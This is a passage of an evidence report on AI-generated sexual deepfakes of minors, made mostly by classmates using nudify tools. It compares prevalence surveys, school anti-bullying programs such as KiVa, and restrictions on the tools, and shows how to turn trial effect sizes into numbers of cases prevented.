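# School Programs and Tool Restrictions: What Reduces AI-Enabled Harassment of Minors

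## What AI-enabled harassment of minors is, and two ways to reduce it

AI-enabled harassment of minors is the use of artificial intelligence to humiliate, threaten or exploit people under 18. Its best-known form is the sexual deepfake, a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Typically, a boy makes one of a girl at his school using a nudify tool, which is an app, website or chatbot that turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Schools and governments have two ways to reduce the abuse. Demand-side measures try to change what people want to do, tolerate or join in with. School anti-bullying programs are the main example. Supply-side measures try to make the tools, accounts or images harder to get, for instance by removing an app from an app store.

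### The Westfield case

One of the first cases to become public happened at Westfield High School in New Jersey. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes the case using court papers and interviews. According to a lawsuit by one girl's family, a male student asked in the summer of 2023 to follow a 15-year-old classmate's private Instagram account, and she accepted. He copied photos of her and several other girls, used an AI app to turn them into explicit images in which the girls were fully identifiable, and shared the results in a Snapchat group. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the nudify tool ClothOff as the alleged app.

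No one seems to have established how many girls were victims at Westfield High School. *Officials: Students at Westfield HS used AI to create fake nude images* (Yané, 2023) reported seven confirmed victims and possibly more than 30. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, gives the higher figure without that qualification.

In October 2023 some tenth-grade girls reported the images to administrators. Francesca Mani, then 14 and one of the victims, told Singer that the school quietly took boys aside for questioning but summoned the girls by name over the intercom. The principal wrote to parents that the school believed the images were gone. Mani's mother said administrators told her they had suspended one boy for a day or two. The district says it investigated immediately, consulted the police and offered the sophomore class group counseling.

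Far more schools have since had a Westfield of their own. Indicator, in *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers across 28 countries*, mapped 88 school incidents, and that count of students is low because many of the news stories behind the map give no number of victims. The law has moved too. Mani's campaigning helped inspire a New Jersey statute of April 2025, which the New Jersey Governor's Office, in *Governor Murphy Signs Bipartisan Legislation* (2025), describes as making it a crime to produce or distribute deceptive audio or visual media to further other criminal activity. A month later the federal Take It Down Act became law. It obliges social media companies to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a verified request, as Banerji (2026) explains in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*

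Minnesota has banned nudification technology. In September 2026 a federal judge denied a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the ban, Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. Victims have also begun to sue the companies that make these tools. One New Jersey teenager is suing the company behind ClothOff over an image that a classmate made of her when she was 14, Fox News reported in *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*.

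School responses have improved less evenly. In the fall of 2025, a Louisiana middle school expelled a victim for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images. Prosecutors later charged two boys, according to an AP report (Hollingsworth, 2026).

### The forms of abuse

Pupils can also make non-sexual fakes, such as a video that puts a classmate in a ridiculous scene or a clone of a classmate's voice saying something shameful. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* (Ringrose, Horeck and Rodda, 2026) includes voices in its definition of a deepfake, and New Jersey's law covers audio. Researchers have studied mocking fakes and cloned voices much less than fake nudes, so any estimate of how common they are among teenagers would be a guess.

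Adults use the same technology on children. He and Billen (2025) point out in *Digital Exploitation* that an offender who once needed a real explicit image to exploit a child now needs only one fully clothed photo. The offender can trade the fake with others, or threaten to send it to the child's family and friends unless the child pays or supplies real images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US tip line, counted 4,700 reported AI-generated abuse images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Hollingsworth. Those totals also depend on how hard companies look for such images, so they do not show that offending rose a hundredfold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report* that misuse of AI for blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its extent remain limited.

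The rest of this report focuses mainly on sexual deepfakes made by classmates, for which the evidence is best. Researchers have surveyed teenagers about them, and reporters and courts have traced individual incidents, but survey estimates of the share of young Americans who have been victims still range from 6% to 36%. This is also the case in which a school has some authority over the maker, the victim and most of the audience.

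Older terms fit these images imperfectly. Researchers usually define bullying as intentional aggression that exploits an imbalance of power and that the bully repeats or is likely to repeat. Cyberbullying is bullying through phones and computers. Harassment overlaps with both, but in American schools it also has a legal meaning: unwelcome conduct based on sex, race, disability or another protected trait that is serious enough to interfere with a pupil's education. A fake nude of a girl easily fits that definition, and parents at Westfield filed harassment complaints.

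Bullying usually implies repetition, so the term is an awkward fit for a boy who makes one image and posts it once. In that case the repetition comes from the audience, because the picture keeps resurfacing, as a researcher at Texas Christian University told Hollingsworth. A school program shown to reduce repeated name-calling may or may not reduce single uploads.

### What victims suffer

The most detailed recent account is *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), based on June 2024 interviews with 25 Australian adults, 15 of them victims of sexual deepfakes and 10 perpetrators. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame and damaged relationships, much as victims of leaked real photos do. Several withdrew from social life. One woman left social media and group chats and was frightened just to be in a room with people.

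Other harms came from the image being fake. Victims felt they had to prove it was not of them and did not know how. One woman found that someone had set up a fake account in her name on the subscription site OnlyFans. When she told her manager it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side hustle. Another woman received the images from the man who had them. He insisted that they showed her and that nobody else would know the difference. For some, the threat alone caused lasting anxiety, before anyone had shared anything.

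The interviewees were adults aged 18 to 49, recruited through a research panel, so the interviews show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. The evidence for children is more indirect. *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem*, a 2025 review for health workers, lists post-traumatic stress, disordered eating and self-harm among children whom abusers exploited online, and infers that a child recognizable in a deepfake may suffer the same trauma. That inference seems reasonable. School can also keep victims in contact with the perpetrators, which adults are mostly spared. At Westfield, Common Sense Media notes, the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys who made the images.

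### From motive to harm

Between a boy's idea and a girl's humiliation lie several steps, and a given measure works on only one or two of them.

The first step is a motive, which is often not hatred. Several perpetrators in the Australian interviews described a joke or an experiment. One called it "just a bit of banter", and another said that they had not expected the image to get back to the woman. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same interviews, uses two theories to explain this. Male peer support theory holds that friends who approve of mistreating women make it feel normal. The theory of neutralization describes the excuses people use when they break a rule they accept, such as denying that anyone was hurt. Common Sense Media found that, among teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 23% thought it less harmful than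 real pornography because "no one gets hurt", although 82% thought that making it without permission should be illegal.

Next the boy needs a tool and a photo. One of the Australian perpetrators found a tool by searching on Google and clicking on a result. Some teenagers use a general-purpose image generator, which can make or edit images of any kind and may or may not refuse sexual requests. The photo is usually already on social media. Of the teenagers who worry about deepfakes, 30% told Common Sense Media that they had made their accounts private. The Westfield girl's account was also private, but accepting one follow request gave access to her photos.

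Teenagers who had shared AI-generated sexual content, or knew someone who had, most often said it was shared through disappearing posts (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%). Teachers and parents see little of any of these, and platforms may not check them until someone complains.

Other pupils who see the abuse, called bystanders, can then pass it on, ignore it, report it or support the victim. Many pass it on. Among teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content of any kind, including content about celebrities and fictional characters, 34% had received some from a friend or acquaintance. Among the 13- and 14-year-olds in this group, the figure was 43%.

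The last step is the response, if anyone tells an adult. Only 13% of the teenagers who had seen such content said they would be comfortable discussing it with a school counselor or teacher. Schools respond to reports in very different ways. Singer found in a police report that an assistant principal at Issaquah High School, near Seattle, had asked a detective what she was supposed to have reported. In Beverly Hills, the school board approved the expulsion of five students about two weeks after a middle school learned of its case. The response also affects motive, because a boy who has seen the last case come to nothing has less reason to hesitate.

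| Step | Demand-side measures | Supply-side measures |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Anti-bullying programs, lessons on consent and the law, penalties for makers | None directly |
| Finding a tool | Warning messages shown to people who search for one | Removal from app stores, search results and advertising |
| Making the image | Warning messages at the point of upload | Bans on nudify tools, refusals by image generators, age checks |
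| Sharing it | Digital literacy lessons | Minimum ages for social media accounts, phone bans at school |
| Passing it on | Bystander training | Removal of images, closure of sites that host them |
| Response | Clear reporting routes, consistent discipline, meetings that repair relations | Lawsuits against toolmakers |

Criminal law falls under both approaches. Penalties for pupils who make images work, if at all, by deterring them, while penalties for companies that sell the tools work by making the tools unavailable.

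### Who acts, how fast, and whom it reaches

A school can run most of the demand-side measures itself, but it has almost no control over the supply side beyond its own network and phone rules. App stores, search engines, AI developers, regulators and courts control the rest, and a superintendent who wants an app removed can do little more than ask. Ringrose and colleagues observe that educators must manage these harms with limited training and no authority over the technology.

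School programs and tool restrictions differ just as much in speed. Banerji reported that Illinois told its schools in 2025 to write deepfakes into their cyberbullying policies, and that in August 2026 principals there were still preparing what they would tell pupils and parents. Lessons then take months, and new pupils who have not had them arrive every September. An app store can remove an app in an afternoon, but passing a law to make it do so is slow, and removals do not always last. Indicator found Meta running advertisements for a nudify tool that it had already flagged several times.

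A school program reaches only the pupils who attend it, so it does nothing about an adult stranger in another country. Whatever it changes in those pupils applies to every tool, including tools that do not exist yet. Removing a tool affects everyone who would have used it, including strangers and pupils whose schools have never taught the subject. But those users may still want to harass someone, and some will find another site, which researchers call displacement. The hardest case is an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can download and run, because its maker cannot switch it off or monitor its use.

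How much displacement to expect depends on who makes the images. Because the images are so easy to make, Flynn, Powell and colleagues argue for regulating the availability of tools, searches for them and their advertising, in addition to criminal law. Their interviews give that argument some support. A man who acts on impulse and takes the first search result might well give up if that result were a warning or a dead link, though a determined one would not. But the interviews covered ten Australian adults with an average age of 37, so they are weak evidence of what a 14-year-old does when the first site he tries is gone.

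## How common the abuse is, and how to turn an effect size into cases prevented

To estimate what a school program would achieve, a district needs to know how many of its pupils now make or are targeted by sexual deepfakes, and what proportion of those cases the program would prevent. Trials of anti-cyberbullying programs give a rough idea of the proportion. The current number of cases is harder to find. Survey estimates of the share of American teenagers who have made such images range from 2% to 55%.

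### How many teenagers make them

Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025, and 55.3% reported having made a nude image with a nudify tool. In Common Sense Media's *Pornography and Sexual Content* (2026), 8% of 1,314 teenagers of the same ages had made AI-generated sexual content. In two surveys by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, 2% of respondents had made a deepfake nude of someone else. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 657 teenagers, and *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024.

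Most of the gap between 8% and 2% seems to come from differences in the questions, because the date and the kind of sample can't explain much. The two late-2025 surveys overlapped, with Thorn's running from November 12 to December 1 and Common Sense Media's from November 21 to December 9. Both used opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and the same research firm, Burson, worked on both.

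Common Sense Media asked, "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" A yes could refer to a nude of a classmate, a cartoon character, a celebrity or the teenager themselves. Among those who said yes, 51% mentioned fictional people and 63% mentioned themselves or people they knew. Thorn defined deepfake nudes as realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person and asked about making them of someone else. That question is much closer to the harm schools deal with, but it also includes nudes of adults. Of the 24 people in Thorn's 2024 survey who said they had made one, 62% had made a nude of an adult and 36% had made one of a minor, so about nine people in 1,200, or less than 1%, admitted making a nude of a minor.

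Part of the explanation for Steel's 55% is that it probably does not describe harassment. The abstract presents it as the share of teenagers who had created at least one image, but the results section applies it to images teenagers had made of themselves. Steel also asked about nudes of other teenagers, made with and without their permission, but the 55% is not the figure for either. Boys reported more of both.

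Steel found that 44% had shared a nude of themselves that they had made with a nudify tool, which is hard to believe even as a figure for self-portraits. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*, only 23.9% of 3,466 American teenagers had ever sent a sext. It would be strange if nearly twice as many had shared a fake nude of themselves as had sent any sext.

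The way Steel had to recruit may account for some of this. Parents could read the whole questionnaire before deciding, and of the 9,098 who saw the consent form, 967 agreed, about one in ten. Steel acknowledges that children whose parents refused may differ from those whose parents agreed. Of the 936 young people who went on to the survey, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17, although the panel company had selected them as teenagers. Steel excluded them, but so many wrong ages suggest that the panel did not always supply the people it promised.

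The pattern of answers is also odd. Steel found no significant difference by age in any of the activities, and none between teenagers who answered alone and the 20% who had a parent present. Other sexual experience online does rise with age. In the Common Sense Media survey, 65% of those aged 13 and 14 had seen pornography, compared with 80% of those aged 15 to 17. Careless answers would make a rise with age harder to see. They would also inflate the total, because Steel offered five options, from "never" to "on a regular basis", and four of them count as having done it. A teenager clicking at random would have a four-in-five chance of being counted as a maker.

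Careless answers cannot explain the whole difference, though. About two-thirds of the sample would have had to click at random to turn a true rate of 8% into 55%, and Steel and the panel company removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. The difference probably comes from some mixture of unusual families, a broad question and bad answers, but nobody can work out the proportions from the published data.

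### How many have had a fake nude made of them

The same surveys give very different victimization rates. In Steel's sample, 36.3% reported that someone had made an AI nude of them without consent, and 33.2% that someone had shared one. Steel regards these figures as a lower bound because the questions left out images made by adults. Thorn's surveys gave 6% in 2024 and 4% in late 2025.

Common Sense Media asked the 586 teenagers in its survey who had seen AI-generated sexual content whom that content showed. Of these, 11% had seen themselves, which is about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed. The figure includes pictures that teenagers made of themselves and misses any that the victim never saw, so it is not quite the same measure as Thorn's. Still, it falls between Thorn's two results, and 4% to 6% is a reasonable planning range for American teenagers.

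The drop from 6% to 4% is not good evidence that the abuse is declining. Four percent of 657 teenagers is about 26 people, and if the true rate were 4%, chance alone could give a result anywhere from about 2.5% to 5.5%. The breakdown by sex shows the risk of reading much into small groups. In the latest Thorn survey, 5% of boys but only 2% of girls reported being the subject of a deepfake nude, while 3% of girls and 1% of boys admitted making one. This is the reverse of nearly every school case that reporters have described, and a handful of joking or mistaken answers would be enough to produce it.

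Surveys elsewhere vary just as widely. Ringrose and colleagues cite a Spanish survey in which one in five participants said that someone had used AI to make naked images of them while they were under 18. That is several times Thorn's figure for what sounds like the same question. Ringrose and colleagues also cite an English survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which could mean receiving one or merely seeing one.

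A 2021 national study in Australia provides a benchmark from before these tools were common. In that study, 7.6% of participants reported that someone had shared a sexual image of them without consent before they turned 18 (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026, *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*). The rate was 10.9% for girls and 3.8% for boys. Steel's 33% for shared fakes alone is more than four times the Australian rate for all sexual images. The countries and years differ, but a gap that large is another reason to doubt Steel's figure.

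Cubitt and colleagues repeated the 2021 questions in March and April 2026 and added questions about AI. According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a notice on the Australian politician's website, they surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimization involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. Because this figure includes friends, and the study counts sexual requests from adults as victimization, the share of young Australians who were themselves victims of a shared deepfake is probably below 4%. However, the study's definition covers only images that someone shared, so it would miss a fake that stayed on a boy's phone.

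UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives the largest estimate of victims. It estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their photos turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. UNICEF and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, then scaled up each country's percentage of victims using its child population and the estimated share of children online. The surveys were part of a project that UNICEF runs with Interpol and ECPAT, a network of groups against the sexual exploitation of children.

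Suppose a country has 10 million children of those ages, 80% of them are online, and 20 of the 1,000 surveyed say yes. The estimate would be 160,000 victims, and five more or fewer yes answers would change it by 40,000. Some of the study's countries had rates as high as one in 25. The study used household surveys designed to cover all or nearly all of each country, which is a sounder method than an opt-in panel. The study's total covers only those 11 countries in a single year, so it is not a world total. It also can't be compared directly with Thorn's figures, which cover a teenager's whole life so far.

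### How many have heard of a case

A third kind of survey asks people what they have heard about. Each summer the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, asks high-school students whether they heard, during the school year just finished, of someone sharing a sexual deepfake of a person associated with their school. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reported that 15% of 1,316 students had in 2023–24. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reported 12% of 1,030 for 2024–25. Chance alone could just about explain a three-point fall between samples of this size. Among parents, the share rose from 7% to 10%.

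These percentages measure how many people have heard of a case, not how many are victims. If one girl's image spreads through a school of 1,500, there is one victim, but all 1,500 students may have heard of the case. The 12% result could mean that every student knew of a case in one out of eight schools, or that 12% of students knew of one in every school, and the survey data can't show which. The person in the image may not be a student, either. Among teachers who had heard of a case in 2023–24, 58% said it showed a student and 43% said it showed a member of staff.

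Laird and colleagues multiplied their 15% by the 15.3 million pupils in American public high schools and got 2.3 million. This is a fair estimate of how many pupils had heard of a case, but it is easily mistaken for the number of victims. Applying Thorn's 4% to the same 15.3 million gives roughly 600,000.

The question does help show how much adults miss. In 2024–25, 12% of students had heard of a case, but only 8% of teachers had. Among students who knew of a case in 2023–24, one in ten said nobody caught the student who shared the image.

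Questions about acquaintances also give higher numbers than questions about oneself. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 13% personally knew someone who had been a target while under 18, and 12% knew someone who had made or passed on such images as a minor, though only 2% admitted making one. These results are consistent because dozens of people can know the same maker.

People also drop the uncertainty from figures like these when they repeat them. In 2023, 11% of the 1,040 children and teenagers whom Thorn surveyed believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other kids. Common Sense Media reported that they "personally" knew someone who had. Ringrose and colleagues attribute the finding to the later survey of 1,200 and write that the minors "know of cases".

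### Which number to use

The low figures may be underestimates. Thorn warns that shame probably keeps its numbers down, and victims cannot report an image they don't know exists. Of the 24 respondents to Thorn's 2024 survey who had made such an image, 27% had never shown it to anyone.

But surveys can also easily overcount rare behavior. If 2% of the teenagers in a survey click yes or no at random, they add one percentage point of false yeses, which would be half of Thorn's figure for makers. So the true rate could be above or below 2%.

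| Survey | Sample and date | What a yes means | Result | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 657 US teenagers, November–December 2025 | Ever made a deepfake nude of someone else; someone ever made one of them | 2% made; 4% were victims | Low estimate of makers; estimate of victims |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20, 2024 | The same | 2% made; 6% were victims | Check on the newer survey |
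| Common Sense Media | 1,314 US teenagers, November–December 2025 | Ever made AI sexual content of anyone, real or fictional | 8% made | High estimate of makers |
| Steel | 557 US teenagers, January 2025 | Ever made a nude with a nudify tool, apparently of themselves; someone made one of them without consent | 55% made; 36% were victims | Reminder to ask separately about self-made images |
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 US high-school students, summer 2025 | Heard of a shared deepfake of someone at school, past school year | 12% | Deciding whether schools need a response plan |
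| UNICEF | About 1,000 children online aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Someone made a sexual deepfake of them, past year | Up to 4%; 1.2 million in total | National budgets and comparisons between countries |

In a high school of 1,000 pupils, the usable American figures suggest that between 20 and 80 have made something of this kind, and that 40 to 60 know they have been victims. A ministry that can fund its own survey would do well to copy Thorn's wording, which describes the offense most closely, and add a time limit such as "since September".

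### From an effect size to a number of pupils

Trials of school programs usually report pupils' average scores on a questionnaire, not how many bullies stopped. Each answer earns points, and researchers compare the average score in schools that ran the program with the average in schools that did not. They express the difference in standard deviations, as a number called Hedges' g. A negative g means less bullying in the schools with the program.

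Across trials of school programs, described in detail below, the pooled effect is g = −0.18 for cyberbullying perpetration (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.09) and g = −0.13 for victimization (95% confidence interval −0.21 to −0.05).

A superintendent can do little with 0.18 of a standard deviation. The usual way to turn it into people goes through the odds ratio. The odds of something are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not, so if 80 pupils in 1,000 have made a sexual deepfake, the odds are 80/920, or 0.087. The odds ratio is the odds with the program divided by the odds without it, and the conversion is

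OR = exp(1.814 × g)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

The number 1.814 is π/√3. It comes from a model in which every pupil has some unobservable tendency to make a fake nude, and those whose tendency exceeds a threshold c do so. Suppose the tendencies follow a logistic curve, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails. If the curve has mean m and scale s, the log odds of exceeding the threshold are (m − c)/s, and the standard deviation is s × π/√3. A program that moves everybody by g standard deviations changes m by g × s × π/√3, so it changes the log odds by 1.814 × g, wherever the threshold lies. The same odds ratio can therefore be used for both common and rare behavior.

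With 80 makers in 1,000 pupils and g = −0.18, the steps are:

1. Odds ratio: exp(1.814 × −0.18) = exp(−0.327) = 0.721.
2. Odds without the program: 80/920 = 0.0870.
3. Odds with the program: 0.0870 × 0.721 = 0.0627.
4. Back to a share of pupils: 0.0627/1.0627 = 0.059, or 59 in 1,000.

So about 21 fewer pupils make an image. If we replace −0.18 with the two ends of the confidence interval, between 50 and 69 makers remain. For victims, g = −0.13 gives an odds ratio of 0.790, which lowers the number from 40 in 1,000 to about 32 (range 28 to 37), or eight fewer.

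The 21 makers and the eight victims are two estimates of the same abuse, so they can't be added to get 29 cases. The two numbers need not match, because one boy can make images of many girls and some victims are targeted by people outside the school.

Multiplying the count directly by the odds ratio gives nearly the right answer when the behavior is rare (80 × 0.721 = 58), but it greatly overstates the reduction when the behavior is common. With Steel's 553 makers in 1,000, this shortcut leaves 399, while the full calculation leaves 472. Using an ordinary bell curve instead of the logistic one leaves 56 makers and 30 victims, so the logistic formula is slightly cautious.

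The starting number matters far more than either of these. The same program, with the same g of −0.18, gives very different results depending on which survey the district believes:

| Makers per 1,000 pupils without the program | Source of the starting number | Makers remaining (range) | Prevented | Pupils taught per maker prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Thorn, nudes of minors only | 5 (4 to 6) | 2 | About 500 |
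| 20 | Thorn, nudes of anyone else | 15 (12 to 17) | 5 | About 180 |
| 80 | Common Sense Media, any AI sexual content | 59 (50 to 69) | 21 | About 50 |
| 553 | Steel, apparently including self-portraits | 472 (427 to 512) | 81 | About 12 |

The proportion of cases prevented varies much less than the number. In each of the first three rows, the program reduces the number of makers by roughly a quarter. The reduction for victims is about a fifth. A district that trusts none of the surveys can still plan by applying those fractions to the number of incidents it knows about. A vendor who promises "80 fewer offenders per 1,000 pupils" has probably used the baseline rate from Steel.

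### What has to be true for the arithmetic to hold

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of pupils and trials behind the pooled effect. It doesn't account for several assumptions, some of which could easily make more difference.

The biggest caveat is that the effect sizes come from programs against cyberbullying, not deepfakes. Those programs mostly deal with cruel messages, exclusion and rumors, which are usually meant to hurt someone. Some of the young deepfake makers who answered Thorn had other motives. One 15-year-old boy said he was curious about "what it would look like". A lesson about kindness may not reach someone who never intends the girl to find out. But a lesson specifically about deepfakes might work better than a general one, since many boys have never thought about the issue. There is no good way to choose between these guesses without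 a trial. If half of the effect carries over, the number of makers falls from 80 to 69 and the number of victims from 40 to 36. If none of it does, the program prevents no cases.

The effects also come from questionnaires that pupils fill in about themselves. After ten lessons on cyberbullying, pupils know which answers the teacher would like, so some of the improvement may be in their answers rather than their behavior. The scales also usually measure how often pupils do things, so an average can fall because the worst bullies cut down from every day to once a week, even if nobody stops. The formula converts any fall in the average into cases prevented, which could overstate the benefit for an act that does its damage the first time.

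The 80 and the 40 are pupils who have ever made an image or been a victim of one, so they include past cases that no program can prevent. A district needs the number of new cases during the program, which the American surveys do not give. If, for illustration, a third of the 40 victims became victims in the past year, the starting number is about 13 in 1,000, and a year of the program prevents roughly three cases instead of eight. That is about one fewer victim for every 370 pupils, provided the school delivers the lessons as well as the schools in the trials did and the effect lasts through the school year.

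## What school anti-bullying programs achieve

A whole-school program combines lessons for every pupil with staff training, agreed rules and a procedure for individual cases. On average across many trials, such programs prevent roughly one in six to one in four cases of bullying. Results vary widely, even for the same program. KiVa, a Finnish program for ages 7 to 15 that is among the most widely used in Europe, halved younger pupils' odds of being bullied in Italy but had no clear effect in Wales.

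### A school year with KiVa

KiVa is based on research suggesting that bullies want status and that onlookers give it to them by laughing or doing nothing. Bullying tends to stop when onlookers step in, so most of the program's time goes to them. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2020) and *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024) report tests of the program in British primary schools and describe what a school has to do to run it.

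Preparation begins in the summer term. In the later trial, two staff members from each school took a two-day course in June and then led the program there. From September, the school displays posters in its corridors and break supervisors wear high-visibility vests.

Class teachers give a 45-minute lesson every second week, for a total of 20 lessons, or 15 hours, over the year. Pupils watch film clips, discuss them in groups and act out scenes. They learn to recognize bullying, to respond safely when they see it and to support the victim. Online games repeat the material at home or in school. There are separate sets of lessons for ages 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 15.

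A team of two or three trained staff handles confirmed cases, following a script. They meet the victim and the bully separately. Some schools choose a confrontational approach, in which the team tells the bully what he or she did and asks the bully to agree to a plan. Others choose a non-confrontational approach, in which the team explains that the victim is having a hard time and asks the bully to help. The victim names some popular classmates, and the class teacher encourages them to befriend the victim. The team meets both sides again one or two weeks later. If the bullying has not stopped, the team repeats the process or moves to other sanctions.

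KiVa requires little of parents, who receive a guide. Other programs require more, such as the Olweus program from Norway, which includes meetings between parents and teachers. Getting parents to take part is hard, though. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Whole-school Interventions* (Balasooriya Lekamge, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 trials. Three of them measured how many parents the program reached, and in all three it reached few.

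The main costs of KiVa are training and staff time. Bowes and colleagues put them at £20.78 per pupil above usual practice in the first year and £1.65 in later years. Those figures are low partly because about 40% of the material overlapped with personal and social education lessons that British schools already had to teach. A district without such lessons would pay more.

### The average effect

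The largest review, *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021), pooled 100 evaluations for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social programs. It found odds ratios of 1.309 for bullying others (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.38) and 1.244 for being bullied (1.19 to 1.31), where a ratio above 1 favors the program. On the more common scale, where a ratio below 1 means less bullying, the results are 0.76 and 0.80.

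They convert these odds ratios into 18–19% fewer bullies and 15–16% fewer victims. The figure for bullies applies where about a quarter of pupils bully others. Where only 2% do, the same odds ratio means about 23% fewer bullies, which fits the reduction of roughly a quarter estimated above for makers of sexual deepfakes.

The Campbell review counts only face-to-face bullying. For cyberbullying, the main source is a 2022 meta-analysis by Polanin and colleagues, which covers 50 studies with 45,371 participants. It is the source of the effect sizes used above, g = −0.18 for perpetration and −0.13 for victimization, or odds ratios of 0.72 and 0.79. These average effects are almost the same as the face-to-face results, even though teachers can't see abuse that happens on phones.

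Many of the cyberbullying programs look a lot like the general ones. Cyberprogram 2.0, from Spain, consists of 19 weekly one-hour sessions of role play, case studies and guided discussion, and also covers in-person bullying. NoTrap!, from Italy, adds an online forum about bullying, which selected pupils monitor.

Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues looked only at randomized trials with pupils aged 12 to 18, the ages that matter most for deepfakes. Every program had to work through lessons, the school environment and the wider community. Pupils in these programs had lower odds of being cyberbullied (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.91) and of being aggressive online (0.63, 0.47 to 0.78). In-person bullying and aggression did not change significantly.

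The 0.63 is the most encouraging number in this literature, but a district should not plan around it. Too few trials contributed to each result for the reviewers to compare grades. They also found a high risk of bias in how 25 of the 28 trials measured the outcome, usually because the results came from pupils' own reports. Polanin's 0.72, which is based on a broader set of studies, falls well within the interval around 0.63.

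Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 meta-analyses in *Effectiveness of bullying prevention-associated interventions among children and adolescents*. Every statistically significant result favored the programs, which is some reassurance that they do no harm on average. But when the reviewers graded the certainty of 100 estimates, they rated 53 very low and only three high. Effect sizes for school-based programs ranged from d = −0.35 for anti-aggression programs to d = 0.29 for the behavior of online bystanders (d is almost identical to Hedges' g).

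The largest effects in Li's review are for music-based programs (d = −0.99) and martial arts (d = −0.65), but both estimates concern aggression or similar conduct problems rather than bullying specifically. The martial arts estimate rests on nine studies with 507 participants, and Li and colleagues rated the methods behind it as poor. A superintendent who can fund only one program should not choose it just because it has the largest estimated effect.

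### KiVa outside Finland

An average is less useful when results differ as much as these do. In the Campbell review, about three-quarters of the variation between evaluations was beyond what chance would produce. KiVa is a good example because researchers have tested it in several countries. Axford and colleagues summarize the earlier Finnish and Italian results. An odds ratio below 1 again means less bullying in the KiVa schools.

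| Where | Schools and ages | Being bullied | Bullying others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, first randomized trial | 78 schools, ages 9–12 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Finland, national rollout, not randomized | 888 schools, grades 1–9 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Italy, randomized trial | 13 schools, average ages 8.9 and 10.9 | 0.52 in the younger group, no significant effect in the older | No significant effect |
| Wales, randomized trial | 21 schools, ages 7–11 | 0.76 (0.55 to 1.06), not significant | 0.89 (0.61 to 1.28), not significant |
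| England and Wales, randomized trial | 118 schools, ages 7–11 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | No difference |

Axford and colleagues reported no significant effect of KiVa in the Welsh trial, but this is weaker evidence that the program failed than people often suggest when they cite it. The trial was just big enough to detect a halving of victimization, from 16% of pupils to 8%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Its estimate of 0.76 was better than the 0.87 that Bowes and colleagues later found with five times as many schools. Taken together, the two trials most likely mean that KiVa has a small effect on victims in British primary schools, which the Welsh trial was too small to detect.

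At the end of the year in the later trial, 17.7% of pupils in KiVa schools and 20.7% in the other schools said they had been bullied at least two or three times a month. KiVa schools had started with a slightly lower rate. After adjusting for that and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.87, or about 22 fewer victims per 1,000 pupils. But the share of pupils who admitted bullying others was no lower in KiVa schools.

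A survey might find fewer victims but just as many bullies for several reasons. Pupils may under-report their own bullying so heavily that the survey misses a real drop in the number of bullies. In the Welsh comparison schools, 19.8% of pupils said they were victims and only 6.7% said they were bullies. Alternatively, the same bullies may have picked on fewer children, or victims with more support may have stopped thinking of themselves as bullied. Only the first explanation would mean that fewer pupils were doing harm, which matters to a school that wants fewer boys making fake nudes.

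### Why results differ

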